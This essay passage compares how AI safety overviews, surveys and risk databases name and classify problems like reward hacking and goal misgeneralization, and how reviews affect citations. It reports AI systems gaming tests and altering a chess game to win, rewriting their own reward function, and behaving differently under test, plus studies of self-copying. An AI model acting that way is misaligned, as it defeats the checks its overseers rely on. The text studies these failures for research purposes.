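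The distinction between specification and robustness resembles two that researchers drew later, between outer and inner alignment in 2019 and between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in 2022. Each depends on whether the designers' objective was at fault. Robustness is the broadest of these ideas because it also covers adversarial attacks and plain incompetence in new situations. But a reader who knew the 2017 test would have immediately understood most of the later distinctions if someone had pointed out the resemblance.

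In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) grouped problems into a new set of four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, and alignment means steering systems towards human values. Systemic safety covers the wider setting, such as using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. They presented the paper as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems, written with five years of hindsight.

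Reward hacking appears in this scheme as "proxy gaming", under alignment. The paper introduces it with the story of a governor of Delhi who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the bounty. It then gives a fifth description of the boat example. Distributional shift falls under "Black Swan and tail risk robustness", and side effects fall under "unintended consequences".

The paper also appears to describe one problem in two places. In the robustness section, Hendrycks and colleagues ask for work on "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that can book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. In the alignment section, they warn that a system may break its objective into smaller goals and end up pursuing those instead. They call these "intrasystem goals", a phrase from a 1977 book on how systems fail. Many researchers would now call the first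 case goal misgeneralization and discuss the second under inner alignment. Both passages cite the same source, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't say that the two are related.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions, each requiring about a dissertation's worth of work. Seven challenges concern the scientific understanding of language models, six concern methods of development and deployment, and five are sociotechnical, meaning they involve society as well as technology. Much of the paper's structure follows the stages of building a language model, with separate challenges for pretraining, finetuning and evaluation.

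None of the challenges is named after reward hacking, but the term appears in passages about agents that keep learning after deployment and agents that learn to exploit the systems monitoring them. Distributional shift appears under "Finetuning Misgeneralizes in Unpredictable Ways". The example there is safety training in English, which carries over to many other languages but can fail for less common ones or for encoded text such as base64.

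In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind set aside the division that DeepMind researchers had promoted and grouped risks by what developers can do about them. In misuse, a user deliberately causes harm. In misalignment, the AI does something it knows the developer didn't intend. In mistakes, the AI causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks come from the interactions of many people, organizations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. The researchers add that this grouping "is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave some risks out. Krakovna, who announced the 2018 division, was also a core contributor to this paper.

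| Overview | Main division | Where reward hacking goes | Where distributional shift goes | Cites an earlier overview | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Wrong objective, costly objective, faulty learning | "Reward hacking", under wrong objective | "Distributional change", under faulty learning | Yes | To wireheading, Goodhart's law and low impact agents |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Specification, robustness (assurance added in 2018) | "Reward gaming", under specification | "Distributional shift", under robustness | Yes | None in the abstract |
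| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | "Proxy gaming", under alignment | "Black Swan and tail risk robustness", under robustness | Yes | Partial, for broad areas only |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Scientific understanding, development and deployment, sociotechnical challenges | No heading of its own; discussed under agents | "Finetuning misgeneralizes", under development and deployment | Yes | None for these two problems |
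| Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misalignment, if the AI knows the behaviour is unintended | Mistakes or misalignment, depending on what the AI knows | Yes | In footnotes, for "misalignment" and "structural risks" |

### The names outlived the divisions

The five overviews each divide the field differently, although their authors knew of earlier work of the same kind and cited it. Other work has used some of these divisions. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), for example, lists systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment as key approaches, though it discusses alignment under a separate problem from the other three. But no major overview was organized around the division used in the one before it.

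Several of the problem names from 2016 have lasted better. "Reward hacking" outlasted "reward gaming" and "proxy gaming", and most of the recent works compared earlier use it instead, although with different meanings. "Distributional shift" was an ordinary machine learning term before 2016 and remains one. Hendrycks and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues discuss distribution shifts in their text, whatever terms their headings use. In 2025, Roytburg and Miller still included distributional shift among the main concerns of AI safety research.

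"Scalable oversight" is also in use, but its meaning has changed. In 2016 the main difficulty was time, since a person could judge the robot's work given a few hours. By 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues were planning for systems more capable than the people overseeing them, where extra hours might not be enough to judge the work. They call their approach "amplified oversight". Anwar and colleagues keep "scalable oversight" in a heading, and Roytburg and Miller compare scalable oversight with research on accountability in AI ethics.

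The remaining two names, "negative side effects" and "safe exploration", are not headings in the 2021 or 2024 overview, and Roytburg and Miller mention them mainly as part of the original five. One likely reason is that language models learned mostly from existing text, so they had little chance to cause damage while exploring. Both names could become useful again as developers train agents that act on live computer systems, where a bad experiment may be impossible to undo.

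Researchers can demonstrate a named problem in an experiment, put its name in a title and search for it, whereas a top-level division mostly organizes one document, and later authors lose little by changing it. When Roytburg and Miller described *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nine years after it appeared, they listed all five problem names and left out the three groups. Two of the five names were already established, though, so the overview isn't responsible for every name that lasted. "Reward hacking" is the clearer success, since it gave wireheading, Goodhart's law and the evolved radio a common name that researchers across machine learning now use.

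### Do new systems and new readers need new divisions?

Anwar and colleagues justify their new structure by arguing that language models are a paradigm shift and raise problems that earlier overviews did not discuss. This is convincing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and for the way models learn from examples in a prompt, because neither topic fits under any heading from 2016.

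It is less convincing for problems that language models share with older systems. In 2025, when METR and others reported models cheating on tests, a reader looking for help would not have found "reward hacking" in the 2024 table of contents and would have had to guess that it was under "Difficulty of Robust Oversight and Monitoring". The overview did predict that the challenges would change form over time, and a list this long can't give every problem a heading. An index of older names would have solved this with little extra work.

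Their treatment of side effects is better. It has a new heading, "Natural Language Underspecifies Goals", and describes how people who instruct an agent rarely mention everything it should leave alone. But the text also uses the old name and explains that researchers had studied the problem in reinforcement learning. It lists solutions from that work, such as agents that ask a person when uncertain or act conservatively, and suggests how to adapt them to language models. A reader who has never heard of the boxes and vases can get from there to the papers about them.

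Sometimes a new division reflects a new judgement about which problems matter. In 2016, one example of distributional shift was an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently believes a region needs more power. In 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe an agent that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They class this as a mistake and leave mistakes out of the paper's scope, because they expect testing and other standard engineering practices to make severe harm from them unlikely. This position would be harder to see in a list that kept distributional shift as a single problem.

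The new distinction depends on what an AI knows, which is harder to establish than whether its data has changed. The case was easy when o3 told METR that its plan did not follow the user's intention, but the boat is a harder case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "know" very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias from training. In another footnote, they explain that their "misalignment" is narrower than some uses of "alignment", and that they would treat many failures involving several developers and users as structural risks. These footnotes are a good guide to how the paper's main categories correspond to those used elsewhere.

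Hendrycks and colleagues rearranged topics for a different reason: they wanted to connect proxy gaming with adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a system. If a neural network supplies the reward, an agent in training will look for inputs that the network scores too highly, much as an attacker would. The connection is useful, but it didn't need a new name, because Amodei and colleagues had already made it in 2016 under the name "reward hacking" and had suggested borrowing defences from adversarial robustness research.

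They also did not tell readers how the names correspond. They wrote that some of their themes extend those of 2016, "such as Robustness and some portions of Alignment", but did not say which portions. A phrase like "proxy gaming, which Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking" would have been enough.

Reaching new audiences is a stronger reason to reorganize. CSET used DeepMind's three categories for its policy briefs. Its 2021 brief on specification distinguishes what the designer wants (the ideal specification), the objective the designer writes (the design specification), and what the system does (the revealed specification). For example, a designer might want a robot to move a mug without breaking anything, write a formula that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects, and then observe how the robot behaves.

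This vocabulary suits people who will never train a model. The brief applies it to Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which learned to prefer candidates like those the company had already hired and gave lower ratings to résumés that mentioned "women's" clubs. It also applies it to compulsory staff training that employees mostly ignore. The first example would fit in AI ethics and the second in management, so the brief brings together cases that technical overviews tend to keep separate. Its endnotes cite OpenAI's post on the boat, the digital-evolution anecdotes and Krakovna's list. One endnote helps newcomers by explaining that "objective function", "cost function", "loss function" and "reward function" mean roughly the same thing.

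Students need more of the vocabulary, because they will go on to read the papers. A textbook chapter on specification gaming from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, equates reward misspecification with the outer alignment problem, a correspondence that Byrnes missed for years. It treats reward hacking as specification gaming in reinforcement learning, and covers reward tampering separately. It notes that "reward design" and "reward engineering" are often used interchangeably. A caption calls the boat example "proxy gaming", crediting a 2024 work by Hendrycks.

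The chapter states these relations more fully than any of the research overviews, but it presents them as settled. A student who then read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would find tampering with the reward listed as one kind of reward hacking. The chapter is also slightly inconsistent, because it uses "reward misspecification" to name the overall problem and then lists it as one of the parts. Adding dates and authors to the definitions would show students that usage varies, without making the chapter much longer.

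*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It draws on about a dozen earlier frameworks, including those of Anwar and colleagues and of Google DeepMind, and divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It tries to be inclusive in its terminology, which is fair to the contributors but doesn't show readers which terms are synonyms.

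The contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2021 overview, and Alan Chan, who advised on the 2024 one. People who have worked on several of these documents can probably translate between them from memory, but newcomers, the main intended readers of the 2024 overview, need the translation written out.

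## Broad surveys and attempts to merge taxonomies

A broad survey has room to explain how the names used in different papers correspond. A problem overview covers a few problems for readers to work on, but a survey covers much of what a field has published, so its writers come across most of the names in use. They choose which papers to include and how to group them. If two papers use different names for what may be one problem, the survey's writers can say that the names match, explain how their meanings differ, or put the papers under separate headings and leave readers to notice the resemblance.

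Synonyms can cause a survey to miss papers at the search stage, before anyone sorts them under headings. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers from 1985 to 2019 by searching three databases for eleven topics, including reward hacking. They adjusted their search terms until about 90 percent of the results were relevant, but that figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed. Suppose 100 papers study the same failure, and 60 of them call it "reward hacking". A search that returns those 60 and 6 irrelevant papers is 91 percent relevant, but misses 40 percent of the literature. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms may have led to over- or underestimates. They add that much interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which made "reinventing more likely".

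### One failure in two surveys

In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) set out to cover the whole field in a way that beginners could follow. They list four properties an aligned system should have, abbreviated as RICE: robustness (it works reliably in varied situations and under attack), interpretability (people can understand its reasoning), controllability (people can direct and correct it), and ethicality (it respects society's norms and values).

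They divide the work of alignment into two phases that repeat in a cycle. Forward alignment trains a system to meet a set of requirements and includes learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. Backward alignment, which includes assurance and governance, checks whether the trained system meets the requirements in practice, sets rules for its development and use, and revises the requirements for the next round. The four properties apply across these areas. Adversarial training, for example, mainly serves robustness, while governance serves all four.

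A newcomer who knows any one of the terms "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "reward tampering" will find the other two within a page of the survey. Ji and colleagues describe reward hacking as the result of optimizing a misspecified reward, and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues. They add in a footnote that reward hacking is, broadly, a kind of specification gaming. They define specification gaming, citing the 2020 DeepMind article, and direct readers to Krakovna's list for more examples. They treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

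Two pages after the footnote, Ji and colleagues write "specification gaming (or reward hacking)", as if the terms were synonyms after all. They also mistakenly cite the DeepMind article as "Victoria et al.", using Krakovna's given name, so anyone who searches for "Krakovna" will find the list but may miss the article.

The most useful passage for a split literature compares the survey's own divisions with outer and inner alignment. It amounts to this crosswalk:

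learning from feedback ≈ goal misspecification ≈ outer alignment

learning under distribution shift ≈ goal misgeneralization ≈ inner alignment

This was in the February 2024 version, about a year before Byrnes noticed nearly the same correspondence. Ji and colleagues also report criticisms of the inner/outer distinction, including that people understand it in different ways.

They call the match approximate, and it fails in places. One topic they put under distribution shift is a system that changes its own inputs to get more reward, such as a recommender that shapes its users' preferences. The match would make this an inner alignment problem. But the DeepMind article treats a traffic system that influences its users' preferences as reward tampering. Ji and colleagues count tampering as reward hacking, which would make it an outer alignment problem.

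Krakovna's list classifies the digital organisms that "played dead" in Charles Ofria's experiment as specification gaming, but Ji and colleagues also discuss them under deceptive alignment, where an AI misleads its supervisors about what it is doing. The new heading is defensible, because the organisms did behave differently under test. But describing them as "intentionally reducing their reproduction rate" is misleading, because they had no intentions and evolution had favoured the ones that stopped replicating during the test.

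Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) organise *Large Language Model Alignment* mainly around outer alignment, inner alignment and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. They thought earlier reviews had concentrated on outer alignment, and they hoped to connect alignment researchers with people who work on making language models more capable. They also note that people use "alignment", "AI alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably, and that "alignment" already means something else in machine translation.

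They are less careful with the names of failures. They put specification gaming under outer alignment and attribute it to Goodhart's law, but their illustration of inner alignment is an AI that wins a game through a loophole that technically satisfies its objective while violating the spirit of the game. This is almost exactly how Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming, and it fits the circling boat, which is an outer alignment failure.

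The same problem appears under a further name when Shen and colleagues explain reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from this "reward model". Shen and colleagues warn that it may learn to write gibberish that fools the reward model, which they call "over-optimization". The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty:

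adjusted reward = reward model's score − β × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those it produced before this training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose sensible answers score 6 and gibberish scores 9. If β is 1 and the divergence is 1 for sensible answers and 5 for gibberish, the adjusted rewards are 5 and 4, so sensible answers now score higher.

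This would be useful to a researcher trying to prevent reward hacking, but the passage doesn't use that term. "Reward hacking" appears a few pages later, in a list of RLHF's fundamental limitations, without a definition or a link to over-optimization or specification gaming.

| Term or behaviour | Ji and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Exploiting loopholes in a task's specification; includes reward hacking | Outer alignment |
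| Winning a game through a loophole | Specification gaming, by their definition | Inner alignment |
| Exploiting a flawed reward model | Reward hacking | "Over-optimization" |
| Goal misgeneralization | Roughly inner alignment | Inner alignment |

Missing a synonym can also make finished work look as if it hasn't been done. Shen and colleagues write that empirical studies of inner alignment are scarce, and describe some experiments that a researcher proposed in 2019. In one, an agent trains in an environment where several simple goals would explain its reward equally well. The experimenter then tests it in situations where those goals lead to different behaviour, to see whether it competently pursues the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues had already done this with CoinRun in 2021. Shen and colleagues discuss goal misgeneralization elsewhere in the survey, but here they present the experiment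 only as a proposal.

They do warn that people may sort failures into inner and outer inconsistently, because a flaw in one can lead to a flaw in the other. That is true, and it would excuse misclassifying some hard cases, but the game loophole is easy to classify. A reader who learned the distinction from that example would get the two terms the wrong way round.

### What later authors take from a survey

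*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) cites Ji and colleagues for their categories. It introduces the RICE principles, then says that outer and inner alignment are used in some contexts and forward and backward alignment in others, without explaining how the two pairs relate. Ji and colleagues place the counterparts of both outer and inner alignment within forward alignment, and backward alignment covers further topics. Without that explanation, a reader could easily but wrongly suppose that "forward" corresponds to "outer" and "backward" to "inner".

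This example illustrates how authors can borrow a survey's headings without the explanation that connects them to older terms. Headings are easy to borrow because they are short and already organized. The crosswalk to those older terms is one paragraph in a long document, and an author who wants a list of principles has no reason to look for it. This is only one paper, and finding out how most authors use the survey would take citation data from many.

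Other works have borrowed from earlier overviews. Shen and colleagues took their main headings from Krakovna's 2022 overview. Juric and colleagues used DeepMind's division into specification, robustness and assurance, and filed reward hacking under specification. They also cited a 2018 survey of the field, which they described as "enumerative and descriptive", both for its suggestions about future research and as a general reference. A general reference lets readers know that a survey exists without introducing them to its vocabulary. Borrowing a definition is more promising, because a good definition can include the term's synonyms.

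### Sorting by evidence

Reviewers who grade evidence have to check whether two studies measured the same thing, because the grade depends on the answer. That check isn't needed to put both studies under one heading in a survey that sorts by category.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies to find out how well existing experiments support the concern that developers could lose control of advanced AI. They identified eight relevant properties, including reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and strategic deception, and assigned each study to one or more of them.

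Three of the researchers then rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to, content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The ratings led to a verdict on each property, from "highly plausible" to "highly implausible". These verdicts describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. They also concern models available up to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The method is still useful for finding false mergers.

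Construct validity includes convergent validity, which means that a test agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity, which means that it can tell that property apart from others. One test of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, did not satisfy the reviewers on discriminant validity. Its scores correlated moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge, so it may partly have measured how capable the models were.

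An invented example shows how these checks catch a false merger. Model A exploits loopholes in 40 percent of its tasks and tampers with its reward in 2 percent, while model B exploits loopholes in 2 percent and tampers with its reward in 40 percent. If a reviewer calls both behaviours "reward hacking" and averages them, each model scores 21 percent. The two then look equally bad in the same way, even though model A's developers need to close loopholes in its tasks and model B's need to protect the reward. A test of convergent validity would expose the mistake, because two measures of the same property should not rank the models in opposite orders.

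Uuk and colleagues list two studies under reward hacking. In one, by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, reasoning models asked to beat a strong chess program sometimes altered the game instead of playing it. In the other, Denison and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they hadn't been trained to do. They did this in less than 1 percent of attempts, but neither retraining them not to game the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

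The review warns that these are "related but distinct phenomena". In Krakovna and colleagues' terms, the chess study found specification gaming by finished models, and the other study found that gaming in training can lead to reward tampering. A survey that listed both under "reward hacking" would follow common usage, but readers might not notice the difference.

Uuk and colleagues pool the studies despite this warning. They judge reward hacking "weakly plausible" and cite the "convergence of two independent studies". If the two studies measured different things, they can't confirm each other, and each would be the only study of its phenomenon. Reward hacking would still be rated "weakly plausible", since goal misgeneralization received that rating based on a single study, but the rating would rest on less evidence than they suggest.

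The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the review's own definition, which limits reward hacking to a reinforcement learning agent that exploits a misspecified reward. Denison and colleagues' models fit this definition better than already trained models playing chess do. Yet the chess study received the higher rating for construct validity, even though the reviewers had concerns about how precisely it defined the property.

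Pooling does affect the verdict on another property, whether models can copy themselves and keep the copies running. One study reported positive results, and another found that models fell short on the subtasks this would require. Uuk and colleagues describe the studies as complementary, because one tested many separate tasks and the other tested fewer but more integrated scenarios. Under their rules, one positive and one negative result make the property "speculative". If they had treated subtasks and integrated scenarios as separate properties, one would have been "weakly plausible" and the other "weakly implausible".

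The reviewers found similar problems elsewhere. They thought their own definition of goal misgeneralization might combine several kinds of failure, and that the one study they assigned to it might have recorded inconsistent behaviour instead. They also thought research on situational awareness mixed memorization with real self-knowledge. The reviewers had to read 19 studies closely to identify these possible problems. A survey as large as Ji and colleagues' could hardly do that for every paper, but it could for the few under its most disputed headings.

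### Seventy-four frameworks in one database

The most direct attempt to merge taxonomies is the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compares the confusion over AI risks to what psychologists call "jingle-jangle fallacies". The jingle fallacy is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is to assume that they differ because their names do. The paper's example of a jingle is "privacy", which in one framework refers to the risk that a model will leak its training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance.

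They began with a systematic search for documents that propose a broad classification of AI risks, which returned 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these by title and abstract, using software that used their earlier decisions to choose which records to show next, and then read 91 in full. The search and suggestions from experts yielded 43 eligible documents. Later recommendations added 22 by March 2025 and 9 more by the end of that year, for a total of 74.

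Five of the researchers copied the risks from these documents into a spreadsheet. They recorded each category's name and description word for word, along with the page number. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks, up from 777 in the first.

Slattery and colleagues sorted them using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They chose an existing taxonomy, tried to assign a sample of risks to its categories, and changed the categories when some risks did not fit. They repeated this until the categories were stable. Because some frameworks describe how risks arise and others describe the harm that results, they went through this process twice and produced two taxonomies.

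The Causal Taxonomy builds on a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies each risk by the entity that causes it (human or AI), intent (whether the outcome was expected) and timing (before or after deployment). Each of these also has an "other" option. The Domain Taxonomy started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas, such as misinformation and malicious uses. Many AI safety risks fit none of these, so Slattery and colleagues added a seventh domain for system safety, failures and limitations. The seven domains have 24 subdomains. The team could code 1,480 of the risks with the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 with the Domain Taxonomy. Most of the rest were too vague or did not meet their definition of a risk.

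The MIT AI Risk Initiative's database puts reward hacking and goal misgeneralization in the same subdomain, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The page that presents the database, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists both as ways people may introduce such behaviour during design and development. This grouping is reasonable for a company checking that it has considered every type of risk, but too coarse for a researcher who needs to know whether the reward was at fault.

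The Causal Taxonomy can have the opposite effect and separate descriptions of a single failure. Coders classify each risk as its source presents it, without trying to infer what the writers meant. This prevents them from merging risks that are actually different, but it can also split one risk in two. For example, one framework might list designers who write bad reward functions, and another might list deployed AI systems that exploit loopholes. Coders would probably label the first risk "human" and "pre-deployment" and the second "AI" and "post-deployment", although both might describe the circling boat.

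Slattery and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the coding. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. The team has not tested whether outsiders would assign the same risks to the same categories, so we don't know how well the taxonomies work as a shared language.

### Who uses it

Slattery and colleagues intend the Repository for developers, policymakers, auditors and researchers. They suggest, for example, that a company could use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a product's design.

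The clearest examples of actual use come from the team and its partners. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers from the MIT project worked with CSET to map more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. The MIT project also uses a language model and both of the Repository's taxonomies to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The project advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

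McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository* summarizes the December 2025 additions for readers of a law firm's website. This is a weaker sign of outside interest, since it shows that some lawyers follow the project but not that they have adopted its categories.

### Two more schemes, or an index?

One objection to the Repository is that it was meant to reduce the confusion caused by dozens of taxonomies but has created two more. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI called the Columbia Convening, includes the Repository in a review of risk taxonomies and notes that it "introduces two new frameworks". The review lists seven domains, but they don't match the Repository's seven. For instance, it omits "malicious actors" and includes "societal well-being". Such errors in a review of taxonomies suggest that the Repository's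 categories are not yet a shared vocabulary.

The team has also kept making taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a second database, which uses five taxonomies to sort more than 2,200 risk mitigations drawn from 47 frameworks. The project's *Harm Taxonomy* rates incidents on 13 types of harm, ten of them based on an earlier CSET scheme. Each taxonomy has a sensible purpose. For example, one of the five for mitigations records which risk a measure addresses, which should help people find possible remedies for a problem. But newcomers now have several more sets of categories to learn.

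The best reply is that people can use the Repository as an index without giving up their own terms. Each entry links to its source, with quotations and page numbers, so a reader who distrusts the coding can check it against the original text. Unlike Krakovna's spreadsheet, the Repository also keeps the old names beside the new categories.

A common index also saves work. Translating directly between every pair of 74 frameworks would require 2,701 crosswalks (74 × 73 / 2), while an index requires only 74 sets of links, one for each framework. Adding another framework takes one more set of links instead of 74 more crosswalks.

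The saving is limited because two risks in the same subdomain may not be the same risk. With 1,506 coded risks in 24 subdomains, the average subdomain contains about 63. A reader can use the index to find which 63 entries to compare, but still has to work out which of them are synonyms. I think this answers the objection for people who want to find related frameworks, but not for those who hoped the Repository would settle what the terms mean.

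Its inclusion rules limit it further. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a paper devoted to reward hacking would not qualify, even if it defined the term carefully. They also excluded documents that discuss existing taxonomies without proposing a new one. This kept the extraction close to original sources, but it also ruled out papers that only explain how existing taxonomies correspond.

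The team could make up for this by adding a column of alternative names. A search for "reward hacking" currently misses entries that say only "proxy gaming". The entries already include page numbers, so anyone who doubted that two names meant the same thing could compare the two passages.

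## What surveys do to citation patterns

A survey can also change which papers people cite, whether or not they adopt its categories. Someone who learns about ten papers from a survey might cite all ten or only the survey. The best evidence on which happens comes from other sciences. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) asked whether review articles promote the papers they cite or "poach" their citations.

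### What happens to the papers a review cites

McMahan and McFarland counted as reviews only articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarize their fields. They treated all other reviews as ordinary papers, so the study probably understates the effects of reviews in general. The full sample has about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals from 1990 to 2016. Annual Reviews articles cited about 9 percent of them.

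A paper's citations usually peak about five years after publication and then decline, so a paper included in a review in its sixth year would probably have lost citations anyway. Because comparing citations before and after a review would therefore be misleading, the researchers estimated a separate rise and fall in citations for each paper and looked for a break in that curve after a review. They also adjusted for the paper's subject, length and number of references, and for its journal's impact factor.

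Reviewers may also choose papers that differ from the rest in other ways. To allow for this, the model includes a measure of "reviewability", which estimates how often a paper could have appeared in a review but didn't. For each review, the researchers found other papers that cited some of the same works and noted what else those papers cited. A work that they cited often but the review didn't cite was a near miss. Papers with more near misses tended to receive more citations, so being the sort of paper that reviewers choose doesn't seem to explain a loss of citations.

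In simplified form, the model is:

log(expected citations in a year) = paper's usual curve + β × log₂(1 + reviews so far) + adjustments

The average β was −0.119. For a first review, log₂(1 + 1) is 1, so the paper's expected citations in every later year are multiplied by e^(−0.119), or 0.89, a loss of 11 percent. McMahan and McFarland write that a third review brings the loss to about 30 percent, but they seem to have applied the 11 percent loss three times. On the logarithmic scale they describe, three reviews count as log₂(1 + 3), or 2, so the loss is 21 percent.

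The effect varied widely between papers. Among papers that had appeared in at least one review, the median predicted effect was a 38 percent fall in citations per review. Around 30 percent of reviewed papers were predicted to gain citations, but only about 12 percent of those were predicted to more than double them.

The 11 percent and the 38 percent differ mainly because they describe different sets of papers. The 11 percent is an average for the whole sample, most of which never appeared in an Annual Reviews article. Those papers provide no information about the effect of a review, and McMahan and McFarland warn that including them may pull the average towards zero. When they let the effect vary only between journals, the average β was about −0.40, a loss of 33 percent, which was close to the average for reviewed papers in the main model. The median for reviewed papers, 38 percent, is therefore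 a better guide to the effect on a typical reviewed paper. Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews 'poach attention' from original research* mistakenly reported it as an average.

In an earlier study, *The kiss of death?*, Lachance, Poirier and Larivière (2014) followed biomedical papers from 1990 that first appeared in a review in 1992 or 1995, and found no significant change in their citations afterwards. Ordinary reviews may have less influence than invited ones. The subject may matter too, because McMahan and McFarland's adjustment for medical and health journals is +0.118, which almost cancels the average of −0.119. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

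### From clusters to hubs

McMahan and McFarland also studied how reviews change the connections between papers. For each review, they drew a network of the works it cited, linking two works whenever another paper cited both. They then compared the network in the seven years before the review with the network in the seven years after.

One example is a 1997 review of models that combine climate science with economics and policy. Before the review, the works it cited formed three clusters, on regional policy, uncertainty and the physical climate. Authors often cited several works from one cluster together, but seldom cited works from different clusters together. After the review, the clusters merged into a denser network around a few central works. One of these had few citations before the review, but authors had cited it alongside works from two of the clusters.

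To test whether this was typical, the researchers measured how long the paths between works were and how tightly the works clustered. Clustering depends on triplets, in which one work has links to two others:

clustering = closed triplets / (closed triplets + open triplets)

A triplet, meaning one work linked to two others, is closed if those two are also linked to each other. If five works are all linked to one another, the clustering is 1. If four of them are linked only to the fifth, which acts as a hub, all six triplets are open and the clustering is 0, but any two works are at most two steps apart. A change from separate clusters to a hub should therefore reduce both the clustering and the average path length.

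Clustering and path length both fell more after reviews than after other papers. In a sample of about 607,000 reference lists, the extra fall in clustering was 0.208 standard deviations. But reviewers often write about young fields, which might be merging anyway. McMahan and McFarland therefore matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with articles published elsewhere whose references had comparable networks, ages and citation counts. The extra fall in clustering shrank to 0.070, about a third of its original size. The extra fall in path length shrank less, from 0.145 to 0.109.

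Works that were already central and also connected different clusters benefited most from a review. Even for a work near the top on both measures, the expected rise in centrality was only a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers acknowledge that these effects are small and that many other factors shape a field.

They repeated the network analysis without the papers that cited the review, and the results hardly changed. They conclude that a review influences people who never cite it. But we would expect the same result if the field was changing by itself and the review only described the change. *Literature Reviews and Innovation*, an essay in the innovation research newsletter New Things Under the Sun, raises this possibility and compares such reviews to newspapers, which record events without causing them. It adds that specialists might see differences between the matched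 fields that citation data would miss. The essay still argues that reviews probably have some effect of their own, partly because the randomized Wikipedia experiment changed which papers chemists cited.

### More connection, less credit

This gives some reason to hope that a survey can reconnect a split literature. McMahan and McFarland built their networks from references instead of vocabulary partly because new specialties often form when groups who "might use different language" for the same ideas come together. If the reviews caused the changes, they helped in the situation alignment researchers face, where groups use different terms for the same ideas.

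But the papers a survey connects may get less credit for their findings. According to *Does Research Being in a Review Article Cannibalize Your Citations?* (McMahan, 2021), this happens because a review makes a field intelligible to outsiders by organizing it around a few works, which then become the standard citations. The essay adds that another reviewer might have chosen different works, and that these choices can reinforce existing barriers, such as those based on gender or race. A group with an unfamiliar vocabulary could easily lose credit in the same way if the reviewer doesn't recognize its best paper.

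The 2020 DeepMind article is probably the hub of the literature on specification gaming, since nine of the eleven recent works compared earlier cite it. Someone who learns about the circling boat from that article and cites nothing else has connected their work to the wider literature, but has not cited Clark and Amodei, who ran the experiment.

This also makes a survey's success harder to measure. In the earlier example of groups A and B, 10 of every 100 references by A's authors went to B's papers, and the cross-citation ratio was 0.25. Suppose that after reading a survey, A's authors cite it in place of six of those 10 references and two of the 90 to A's own papers. B's papers then receive 4 of the remaining 92 references, and the ratio falls to 0.11, even though A's authors know more about B's work than before. A fair test would count references to the survey separately and check how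 often later papers cite A's and B's work together.

Authors can avoid the loss of credit by citing the original paper as well as the survey. This also gives them a reason to read the original, and they may notice where the survey has simplified it.

### How far this carries over to alignment

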